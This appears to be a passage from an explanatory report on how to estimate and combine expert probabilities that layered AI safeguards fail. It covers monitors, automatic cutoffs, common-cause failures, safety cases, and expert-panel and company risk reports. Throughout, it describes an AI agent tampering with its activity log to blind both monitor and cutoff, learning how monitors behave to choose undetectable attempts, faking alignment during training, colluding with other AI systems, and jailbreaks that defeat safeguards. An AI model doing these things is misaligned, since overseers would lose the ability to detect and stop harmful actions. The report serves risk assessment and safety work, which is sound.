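Finally, the company can check whether realistic uncertainty would change its decision. Its performance-weighted estimate was 2.2%, below the 5% limit. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of five, the miss probability could be from 0.4% to 11%. Lewis and colleagues thought a factor of five was too small even for reactors.

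## How should estimates for separate layers be combined?

Suppose the invented company adds an automatic cutoff alongside the monitor. The cutoff is a program that reads the agent's activity log and revokes the agent's access if the log contains a dangerous pattern such as mass deletion. The experts put each layer's miss probability at 5%, a round figure close to the weighted estimate for the monitor. If harm gets through only when both layers fail, its probability is 5% × 5% = 0.25%, or one attempt in 400, provided the cutoff is no more likely to fail when the monitor has failed. That condition is doubtful for two programs that read the same log.

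### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches into what could happen next. Here it starts with the agent's attempt and splits on whether the monitor flags it in time, then on whether the cutoff works. To get the probability of an outcome, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the path to it. Where the monitor misses the attempt, the analyst needs the probability that the cutoff fails given that miss. This could be much higher than the 5% chance of failure that experts give for the cutoff on its own.

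A fault tree runs the other way, from the failure back to its causes, and its branches meet at gates. At an AND gate, every cause has to occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each cause does *not* occur and subtracts the result from 1. For the monitor, the company might estimate a 2% chance that the agent hides the action among harmless ones, 1% that the log is tampered with, 1.5% that the monitor misreads the code and 0.5% for all other causes. Combined at an OR gate, these give 4.9%, or about 5%.

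A fault tree can supply the probability at each split of an event tree. According to Jackson and colleagues, the *Reactor Safety Study* was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree.

### What a tree gains and loses

The person who maintains the log can estimate how easily an agent could tamper with it, and needs no opinion on how well the monitor reads code. A tree also shows where experts disagree. Murray and colleagues use their models of cyberattacks to find which steps hold attackers back and which uncertain input most affects the total, so researchers know what to study next. Some of this value comes from drawing the tree, before anyone assigns numbers.

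But a tree includes only the paths that somebody drew. The company's tree assumes that a flag always prevents harm, although a person on duty still has to act on it. Suppose that person is too slow for one flagged action in ten. Then the first line of defense fails in 5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5% of attempts, and even if the cutoff is independent, the total is 0.73% instead of 0.25%. The company's answer would be too low by a factor of about three, even if the experts' estimates for both layers were exactly right.

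Analysts can add a "leak" term, the probability that the failure happens in a way that isn't on the tree. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term matters but set it to zero for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues report that many current AI risk models may give only lower bounds, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. The leak is also hard to estimate, because people easily overlook missing branches.

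Adding detail to a model does not always improve its estimates, partly because each new input might be related to the others. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. Jackson and colleagues find that most current models assume all inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Jackson and colleagues also report that experts at their workshop doubted whether complex models were worthwhile with such poor data, since the extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

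A quick check is to ask the experts for the overall probability of failure as well as the probability for each layer, before they see the result calculated from the tree. If an expert gives each layer a 5% chance of failing but thinks both would fail in 3% of attempts, the expert may be inconsistent or may have in mind a path that the tree leaves out. If the experts agree on every layer but disagree about the overall probability, they disagree about the tree, and multiplying the agreed estimates would hide that disagreement.

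### One cause that defeats both layers

A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several safety layers at once. The company's layers have an obvious candidate, because an agent that tampers with the log can blind both the monitor and the cutoff. Suppose this happens in 1% of attempts, so that it accounts for a fifth of each layer's 5%. The other 4% of each layer's failures are independent. Harm then gets through if the agent tampers with the log, or if both layers fail for separate reasons:

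1% + 4% × 4% = 1.16%

This is about 1.2%, nearly five times the figure for independent layers, and log tampering accounts for most of it. Reliability engineers describe the shared fraction with a number called the beta factor, here 0.2. The total depends on it heavily:

| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Two 5% layers both fail | Three 5% layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
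| 5% | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If the layers fail independently, adding a third makes the system 20 times safer. If a fifth of each layer's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three, the third layer barely helps, and the company would do better to protect the log.

Wrongly assuming independence causes a smaller error at an OR gate than at an AND gate. For two causes with a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.75% if they are independent and 5% if they always occur together, so the assumption overstates the risk by less than a factor of two. At an AND gate, the same assumption can understate the risk by a factor of 20.

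Few experts will have good intuitions about beta factors. The company can instead ask them how likely the cutoff is to fail if the monitor has just missed a seriously harmful action. The answer would be 5% if the two layers failed independently, and it is 23% in the log example. The question makes experts consider what a miss might mean, such as that the log is wrong or that the agent is more capable than anyone thought.

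### How often real layers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often programs that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect fail together. The test set contained 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it too about half the time. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. That 1.3% is just seven actions, so the true figure could be noticeably different.

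If the monitor and the cutoff overlapped as much as the two judges, the company's total would be about 2.4%. An independent layer that missed 20% of attempts would bring it down to 1%, even though it would do four times worse when tested alone. Similarly, in Yang's data, an expanded set of rules missed a fifth fewer actions than the original set but caught no more of the actions that a group of three judges had let through.

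Judges might fail together because they were built in similar ways, or because some actions are hard for any judge to recognize. Suppose that nine attempts in ten are easy, and each layer misses 1% of them, while one in ten is hard, and each layer misses 41%. Each layer then misses 5% overall. Even if the layers are independent within each kind, both fail in

90% × 1% × 1% + 10% × 41% × 41% = 1.7%

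of attempts, about seven times the 0.25%. Yang tried to separate the two explanations and found that difficulty accounted for anywhere from 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how one measured it. The company therefore can't assume that buying its second layer from a different vendor would solve the problem.

No agent was trying to beat the checks in Yang's study. In the example above, an agent that could tell which attempts were hard would choose only those, and both layers would fail 17% of the time. Even without an adversary, pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between independence and complete overlap on an outside set of actions, where every layer missed most cases.

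Without measurements, the company can still compare how its layers could fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, did this for seven AI safety techniques. They listed seven conditions under which techniques might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends during training to share its developers' goals, and judged which techniques each condition would threaten. Shared conditions matter because they make failures correlated. In the paper's example, if ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

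Three techniques that fit easily into current practice have mostly the same weaknesses. Training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Training on ratings from another AI and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are both vulnerable to those five and to collusion between AI systems. A more promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and direct changes to a model's internal states. The only condition Dung and Mai found that clearly threatens both is that a model might learn the wrong general lesson from its training.

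Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table records two researchers' yes-or-no judgments, and two techniques that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions. But a company could draw up a similar table for its own layers in an afternoon, and any condition that threatens all of them could be a common cause of failure.

### Carrying a range through the calculation

The experts' 5% is an average over the miss rates they think are possible. Suppose they think there is a 75% chance that the agent has no special knowledge of the monitor, in which case the monitor would miss 1% of attempts. They think there is a 25% chance that the agent has learned how the monitor behaves, in which case the monitor would miss 17%. The mean miss rate is then 5% and the median is 1%. Suppose the same figures apply to the cutoff.

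Analysts usually combine such estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random miss rate for each of the two layers from the experts' distribution for that layer, multiplies the two rates, and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, the recorded results form a distribution for the whole system's miss rate.

If the computer draws the two rates separately, the mean result is 0.25%. But an agent that has studied one layer has probably studied the other. If the two rates are always high together or low together, the mean is

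75% × 1% × 1% + 25% × 17% × 17% = 0.73%

which is almost three times as high, without any common cause such as log tampering. A simulation that draws every input separately therefore assumes that whatever makes one estimate wrong has no effect on the others. The output can look very thorough and still rest on that assumption.

The median result is 0.01% either way, because in most draws both rates are 1%. The mean is much higher because a 1% rate can fall by at most one percentage point but can rise by far more. The ratio of the mean to the median grows with each added layer. If there were a third layer like the other two, and all three rates rose and fell together, the median would be one in a million and the mean about one in 800.

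As with a single layer, the company needs the mean, so multiplying the experts' "best guesses" can make the system look safer than it is. The whole distribution is also useful. In this example, nearly all the risk comes from the 25% chance that the agent has learned how the layers work, so the company should try to find out whether it has.

Murray and colleagues fit each expert's answers with a beta distribution, which statisticians also use as a prior for test results. In each round of the simulation, they take all the inputs from a single expert. Suppose an optimist gives each of two layers a 1% chance of failing and a pessimist gives each a 9% chance. Multiplying each expert's two estimates and then averaging the products gives a 0.41% chance that both layers fail. Averaging the experts first gives 5% for each layer and only 0.25% for both, because it discards the pessimist's belief that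 both layers are weak.

### Safety cases with many parts

A safety case also has parts to combine, but they are claims that must all be true. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its conclusion is that if a new kind of attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the AI system offline within seven days. This depends on three claims: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the system is offline within one more day. Each claim needs evidence, and four side-claims justify the steps of the argument, which makes seven components.

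Barrett and colleagues, who also tried using a panel of language models to supply such confidence figures, compared two ways of combining them. The product method multiplies the seven confidences. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where a doubt is 1 minus the confidence, and subtracts the total from 1. If every component has the same confidence *p* and the developer wants 95% confidence in the conclusion, then:

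- Product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9929

By either method, each component needs about 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to reach for any of the claims, and the fragment is only a small part of the full safety case. By the product method, an argument with 50 components would need 99.9% confidence in each. With lower made-up inputs, including confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three claims given their evidence, the product method gave 20% confidence in the conclusion. The sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

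The product method assumes that the components are independent. The sum of doubts doesn't need this assumption, although Barrett and colleagues list it for both methods. If the figures for the components are right and the components together imply the conclusion, confidence in the conclusion cannot be lower than the sum-of-doubts figure, however the doubts are related. It can be much higher if the components are linked, as they might be when one well-funded team is responsible for detecting attacks, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. Seven components at 95% give 70% by the product method and 65% by the sum of doubts, but if they are all true or all false together, confidence in the conclusion should be 95%. Assuming independence therefore tends to understate the strength of a long argument and overstate the strength of a stack of layers.

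Both methods also produce a lower confidence figure when a developer spells out a hidden assumption, because this adds another component, even though the argument has become clearer. For this reason, Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, lets analysts adjust the numbers by hand. Its creators also advise caution about treating the numbers as absolute probabilities.

Two arguments for a claim can justify more confidence than one if either would be enough to support it. If each has a 90% chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that such diverse arguments might help, but leave open whether developers can reach the confidence needed for the most serious harms.

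Ord and colleagues describe how physicists used this approach to assess whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create a black hole that swallows the Earth. The physicists first argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, they argued, it would probably keep its electric charge, and the charged black holes that cosmic rays must already have produced would have done visible damage. If that argument was also wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

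The company could similarly supplement its tests of the monitor with evidence that one copy of its backups is physically disconnected from any system the agent can reach. This second argument would hold even if the monitor missed everything, but it covers only the backups. Both arguments could still fail if the company is wrong about what the agent can access.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

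The 1.2% assumes that the company's tree, its beta factor and its arithmetic are all sound. The formula that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments allows for the chance that they aren't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and that both layers would then fail 30% of the time. The chance that both fail is then:

1.2% × 90% + 30% × 10% = 4.1%

About three-quarters of this total comes from the second term. Even if the company improved the layers until the chance of failure under its own model was zero, the total would still be 3%. Errors in the other direction matter much less. If the 10% chance were instead a chance that the layers never fail together, the estimate would fall only from 1.2% to 1.1%.

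To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues suggest judging separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculation is correct. The company's theory might fail because a fixed miss probability can't describe a smart adversary's behavior, and its model might fail because it is missing a branch. If the company puts the chances of failure at 3% for the theory, 5% for the model and 2% for the calculation, the chance that at least one fails is about 10%.

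These figures are guesses, but there is some evidence about how often careful people make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite studies implying that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, and a check of papers in two leading journals that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Models can also fail, as in 1954, when the designers of an American nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

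The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. A safety analysis for an earlier particle accelerator used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a certain disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the risk it reported. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the analysis. It had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. They corrected the argument and still found that the risk was tiny.

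The probability of failure if the argument is wrong, here 30%, is the hardest number to defend, because it applies to a situation the company by definition has not understood. The company also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. If expert B gave a high miss probability because they feared some unknown kind of attack, the 5% already includes part of the second term. The analyst can reduce this problem by asking the experts to assume the tree is complete when they estimate its parts, and asking separately how likely it is to be incomplete.

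Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation and supporting it with separate theories and models. If such checks cut the chance of a wrong argument from 10% to 5%, the company's total would fall from 4.1% to 2.6%. Protecting the log so well that the two layers became independent would lower the total only to 3.2%. But a second team that starts from the first team's tree will probably miss the same branches, so it should draw its own tree before seeing the first.

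## What have experts estimated about AI safeguards so far?

The invented company could skip much of this work if someone had already estimated how often a monitor like its own misses a seriously harmful action. The main published studies contain no such estimate, though their figures could be presented as evidence that safeguards work. Their panels have judged whether safeguards are useful, how much risk would remain if companies and governments adopted them, and how much an AI model would help an attacker who got past them.

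### Agreeing that a safeguard helps

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts, most of them from universities and nonprofits, about 27 measures that AI companies could take. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks, such as disruption of critical infrastructure. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, though few did. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents would help. Agreement ranged from 51% to 84% for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, the measure closest to the company's monitor.

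These percentages measure how many experts expect a reduction, but not how large a reduction they expect. Suppose all ten members of a panel think a filter would cut a risk by 5%. Six of them think an audit would cut it by 90%, and four think the audit would do nothing. The filter gets 100% agreement and the audit gets 60%, although the average expected reduction is 5% for the filter and 54% for the audit.

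The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it. This is reasonable for a study meant to inform European regulation, but it leaves out many ways a safety layer fails in practice. An expert could strongly agree that monitoring is effective and still think a company's own monitor would miss half of all attempts.

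### Risk with and without safeguards

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, did collect probabilities. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a three-round Delphi process in late 2025. Experts judged only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, as some single hurricanes have.

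The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. The average chance of catastrophe fell for every risk, including these four:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 56% |
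| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 57% |
| AI misalignment (systems pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% | 53% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 42% |

Saeri and colleagues never specified the safeguards, so we can't conclude from their study that experts expect safeguards to remove about half the risk. They kept the description short because they worried that a detail such as a budget would anchor people, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured a few voluntary audits, and another an international licensing system. The researchers also did not ask which measures would work.

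The answer form may also have affected the results. It had five levels of harm, so each level's equal share is 20%. In the model described earlier, people mix their real belief with the equal share. Someone who gives the equal share a weight of 20% and believes that catastrophe has a 1% chance would state 4.8%. This may partly explain why all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The same tendency would make safeguards look weaker than the experts believe they are. Someone with the same weighting who thinks mitigations would cut a risk from 20% to 5% would state 20% and 8%, so a 75% reduction would look like 60%.

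The estimates for separate risks are also easy to combine wrongly. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85% if these risks were independent, but it could be little higher than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone if they mostly occurred together. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a joint probability, because they did not ask for one and the risks are probably correlated.

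In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked about more specific safeguards and a more specific harm. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus.

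The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* then also supposed that AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, and that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen their customers and orders. With both kinds of safeguard in place, their median estimate fell to 0.4%.

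The safeguards' estimated effectiveness depends on which risk is compared. The total risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 68%. The risk that AI adds falls from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a reduction of 89%. The second figure is closer to what an AI company wants to know, but it is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the median with safeguards had been 0.5%, a barely different opinion, the share of the added risk that remains would have risen from about 11% to 21%.

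The 11% figure covers the jailbreak filter, closed models and the screening of DNA orders together, and it includes people who never try because the safeguards look too hard to beat. It is therefore not the chance that the filter alone fails. An AI company that reported it as the performance of its own filter would be crediting the filter with the effect of DNA suppliers' screening.

### Where the forecasts met results

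Nobody will be able to check the epidemic forecasts soon. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that outcome will have been only about 1% more likely under an estimate of 0.3% than under one of 1.5%. But the same panel also forecast how quickly AI would improve, and those results were known almost immediately.

The experts estimated that the yearly risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. But the institute ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

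If the experts meant their conditional forecast literally, they should then have put the risk for 2028 at about 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the institute's later survey of a new panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median estimate was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, which could explain some of the gap between 1.5% and 0.3%. People may also react more strongly to a capability they are asked to imagine than to one that already exists. If so, the 1.25% estimate was probably too high for the same reason, and part of the reduction that experts credited to safeguards came from overestimating the threat in the first place.

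Parry and colleagues could also compare the new panel's forecasts with a randomized trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half the groups in such a trial serve only as a comparison, so one group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, some of them with their biological safeguards removed. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks:

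| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results was not statistically significant, so the second panel had overestimated how much models would help people with laboratory work. The first panel had expected models to take longer to pass a written test than they did. A company can't correct its experts by making all their AI forecasts more pessimistic or more optimistic, because the direction of the error depends on what they are forecasting.

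The virologists made the largest errors, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so the result could also be due to chance, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing a firm conclusion from it.

Participants' accuracy on the trial again made little difference to their estimates of the larger risk. Parry and colleagues ranked participants by their accuracy on 12 questions with known answers. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% among the top fifth and 0.3% among all participants. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the whole panel, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

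After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. A rise of less than fivefold is reasonable, since someone who can do the laboratory work must also obtain materials, avoid getting caught and want to cause an epidemic.

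The range of estimates narrowed considerably in the second survey. By then, participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so imitation may explain some of the new agreement.

### From benchmark scores to damage

SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, tries to make the steps between a test score and real harm explicit. Its method, which Murray and colleagues describe, starts with a scenario made of an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. For example, a criminal group might send deceptive emails to a large company, install malware and demand a ransom. The yearly damage is then

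number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

The analysts first estimate each of these without AI. They then choose indicators of what a model can do, such as its benchmark score, and use IDEA panels to estimate how each part of the formula changes with the score. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part, and the Monte Carlo simulation described earlier turns these into a range for the yearly damage. The analysts want to be able to make statements such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". Murray and colleagues are also trying out language models as estimators.

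Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups each make four attempts a year. The emails work 30% of the time, the malware works 25% of the time, and the last step, a theft or ransom demand, works 40% of the time. An attempt then succeeds 3% of the time, so there are six successes a year, and at $5 million each they do $30 million in damage. If AI raises only the malware figure, from 25% to 35%, the damage rises to $42 million. If it raises all three figures by that same proportion, the damage rises to $82 million. A model that helps a little with every step can therefore do more harm than its effect on any one step would suggest.

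The method's best feature for calibration is that analysts can eventually compare its predictions with real outcomes. If a model of cybercrime predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly totals do not change, analysts know something is wrong with the model. They cannot make this check for events that have never happened, because no comparable record exists.

SaferAI also tested the benchmark step in a two-hour online workshop, and its malware study shows how much judgment that step requires. Murray and colleagues told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group without AI would succeed in developing and deploying malware 25% of the time, a figure from professional forecasters. They then presented five hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team on each task had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success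 if its language model could solve that task but nothing harder.

Five experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Twenty experts were invited and seven answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

The experts had worked in two groups, and by the fourth task, each group had settled on its own view:

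| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought that hacking puzzles are too tidy to provide much evidence about real attacks. Before the discussion, expert 3 was closer to group B than to the rest of group A. If the organizers had put expert 3 in group B, the final answer might well have been in the thirties. The five estimates average 48%, though nobody on the panel gave that figure. Anyone who saw only one group would have thought that the experts agreed.

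The baseline may also have anchored the experts' estimates. On the first task, several experts gave answers like 25.5% or 27%, and nobody gave an estimate below 25% on any of the first four tasks. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

The study measured added capability, not the performance of a safeguard. Murray and colleagues split the malware step into the chance that the criminals gain access to the model's capabilities and the chance that they succeed once they have access. They asked the experts to estimate only the second, assuming that the criminals had access, for instance through a jailbreak. A safeguard that blocks access lowers the first chance. If access raises the chance of success from 25% to 35%, and safeguards fail to block access 20% of the time, the criminals' overall chance is 27%. The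 workshop provides no evidence about the 20%, which is the miss probability.

### From testers' hours to yearly harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a hypothetical developer could measure how long people need to get past its safeguards and use the result to estimate yearly harm. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause a large-scale disaster with an AI assistant's help.

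The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person might make. It then pays a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, to get useful answers to those requests. This produces a curve of how many requests each tester fulfilled after a given number of hours. To keep account bans from slowing the work, the developer tells testers when a ban would have occurred and adds the time a real user would have lost.

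The next step rests on the idea that safeguards cost an attacker time. If a person needs six months to reach some chance of success with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards would take six more, they need a year to reach the same chance with a protected one. Many people would give up before then. With invented figures, for safeguards that double the time needed:

| Time people will invest | Share of people | Chance of success, no safeguards | Chance of success, safeguards |
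|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 6 months | 40% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 10% | 4% |

The average chance of success is 2.85% without safeguards and 0.8% with them. Suppose the chance would be 0.3% without the assistant and 20 people try each year. The assistant then adds about 0.51 successes a year without safeguards and 0.10 with them. Multiplying each figure by the expected damage from a success gives the added harm, which the developer compares with the most it is willing to accept.

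In this calculation, the hours come from a test, and experts estimate how many people would try, how long they would persist, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues also cite "expert assessment" as evidence for several other parts of the safety case, such as whether the harmful requests are representative. They call their example a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning they err toward overstating the risk.

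One of these assumptions is that attempts are independent. A jailbreak posted online could help every attacker at once, so Clymer and colleagues simulate one that works on everything suddenly appearing. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. The developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month. This simulation accounts for a shared cause of failure better than a single yearly probability would, provided the developer notices the jailbreak and its publication does not attract more attackers.

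The method would be harder to apply to the invented company's agent. It works best when harm requires many requests over weeks or months, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats for future work. An agent that already has access to the company's backups might need only one command to cause harm. It might also keep trying after a person would give up, so a safeguard that takes 200 hours to defeat could stop most novices but not the agent. The company could still count how many hours its outside testers need to get an action past the monitor and use the results to compare two monitors, even without a way to turn the hours into a probability.

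### How companies state their confidence

The best-documented conclusions that developers have reached about the risk from their models are in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that models from the AI company Anthropic would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic used almost the same words for its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August the company had raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

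These ratings show which way the company's view moved, but not how far. Two readers could agree with a rating of "very low" but disagree about whether to release the model, because one takes it to mean one in 100 and the other one in 100,000. Nobody can score the rating afterwards either. Murray and colleagues mention a proposal to use broad likelihood bands with defined odds, which would be more specific than a word but wouldn't require a precise probability. For example, "low" might mean between one in 1,000 and one in 100.

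Verbal ratings are also hard to combine, because there is no rule for multiplying "low" by "somewhat low". Anthropic's August report splits the expected harm from misalignment into several terms, each the product of further factors, and rates many of these as "low", "somewhat low" or "very low". Much of the argument also relies on a single claim, that the models are unlikely to be capable of serious misbehavior without leaving evidence. If that claim is false, the absence of evidence is no longer reassuring in several parts of the argument at once, much as tampering with the log would cause both of the invented company's layers to fail.

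METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

That record deserves some weight, but less than it might seem to. By the 3/*n* rule, six quiet weeks would rule out only incidents that happen more often than about once every two weeks. A quiet period is also weaker evidence against a model that waits before misbehaving than against one that acts recklessly.

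METR was more critical of a different argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, also covers the risk that models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and rates it very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this rating. That conclusion expresses lower confidence in the argument, which is different from saying that the risk is high. Readers could not tell the two apart if a company published only a rating.

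Outside review is also limited because reviewers depend largely on what the company gives them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, found the August report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Companies can also leave things out without knowing it. According to a commentary on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after it disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Experts estimating how well those classifiers worked during that time would have been judging a safeguard that was not fully in place.

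Direct testing can correct this kind of mistake, and a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic found gaps in the company's monitoring of AI agents.

### Seeds, calibration and shared failures

None of the panels' headline figures give more weight to experts who did well on seed questions. They are medians, simple averages or shares of people who agreed. The studies differ more in whether anyone could check the experts and in how they treated failures that share a cause:

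| Study | Check against known answers | Treatment of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | None possible, since experts gave no probabilities | Rated each measure separately |
| Saeri and colleagues | None, though they warn that the experts may be poorly calibrated | Say that risks are probably correlated, but did not ask |
| Williams, Righetti and colleagues | Forecasts of AI progress, which proved too slow | Asked about the safeguards as a package |
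| Parry and colleagues | 12 questions about one trial | Not relevant, since they asked about no safeguards |
| Murray and colleagues, malware study | None | Asked about one step, given success in earlier ones |
| Clymer and colleagues | None, since the developer is hypothetical | Assume independent attempts, but simulate a shared jailbreak |

The 12 trial questions are the closest thing to seed questions. But they all concern one experiment, so someone who correctly guessed that novices would struggle would do well on many of them. They also test knowledge of what models add rather than what safeguards prevent.

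The biological study asked experts about a whole package of safeguards, which avoids the error of multiplying separate miss probabilities as if they were independent. But each expert still had to account for shared causes of failure, and a reader can't tell whether they did. No panel in the table was asked how likely a second layer is to fail when the first has just failed, which is the most important question for layered safeguards.

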